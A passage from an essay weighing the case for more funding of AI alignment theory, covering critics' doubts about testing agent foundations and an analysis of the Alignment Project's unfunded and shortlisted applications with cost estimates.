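In the longest reply to Altair, the critic objects that he doesn't test his theories on humans or current models. The critic also alleges a selection effect, in which people remember the mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the much larger amount that didn't. Computation may be an exception in having a simple formal definition, and agency may not have one. Altair's precedents don't fully answer the demand for tests, because cosmologists who couldn't rerun the Big Bang could still use telescopes to observe what it left behind.

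Another critic compared agent foundations to string theory and complained that it had persistently failed to produce testable predictions about current or near-future systems. A theorist replied by citing their own prediction that language models would approximate Solomonoff induction reasonably well without extra training. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable explanation and favours simple ones. An experiment apparently confirmed the prediction. The theorist called the connection "very loose", and one result doesn't establish a track record. But it shows that an experiment can bear on this kind of theory, which is awkward for critics who consider it untestable and for Altair, who sees no use for experiments in his own work.

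Some of the doubts come from theorists. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, one of them writes that an additional person would do more good by helping to slow AI down. The author stays in agent foundations because of a comparative advantage in theory. Theory can be the best use of one mathematician's time without being the best use of an average newcomer's, so a donor should ask what each applicant would otherwise do.

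Most of this dispute concerns only agent foundations. Work on AI debate or learning theory starts from methods that developers could use to train models, so researchers can check at least some of its assumptions against real training. It seems easier to investigate whether training reaches the equilibrium that a proof relies on than whether agency has a neat definition. The case for more money therefore currently looks stronger for debate and learning theory than for agent foundations. But if superintelligence takes decades to arrive, slow work on agency would have much longer to produce useful results.

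### Unfunded applications

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and funded 60, or less than 7.5%. People who want more money for theory can cite this as evidence that many more people were willing to work on alignment than the project paid for. But the rejected projects weren't necessarily good, since a programme offering up to £1 million will attract weak applications as well as strong ones. Many doctoral programmes also accept fewer than one applicant in ten, and few people would conclude from this alone that those programmes' subjects are neglected.

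The applications are also poor evidence about theory, because the total includes every kind of alignment research. Some applicants may have found funding elsewhere, and others may have done the work without it.

The 41 projects that were shortlisted but not funded are more informative. The AI Security Institute had already judged all applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and team ability. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the shortlisted proposals in detail. Funding all 41 at an average of £250,000 to £450,000 each would have cost about £10 million to £18 million. If 30% of that had gone to theory, it would have paid for roughly 26 to 46 person-years at £120,000 each.

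The figure is an upper limit on what a larger budget could have funded from the shortlist, because the reviewers may have rejected many of the 41 on their merits. Altair wanted more money to give to Dovetail's applicants, which is more direct evidence, though on a tiny scale. To provide similar evidence for the Alignment Project, the institute would need to disclose how many of the 41 its reviewers would have funded with a larger budget, and how many of those were theoretical.
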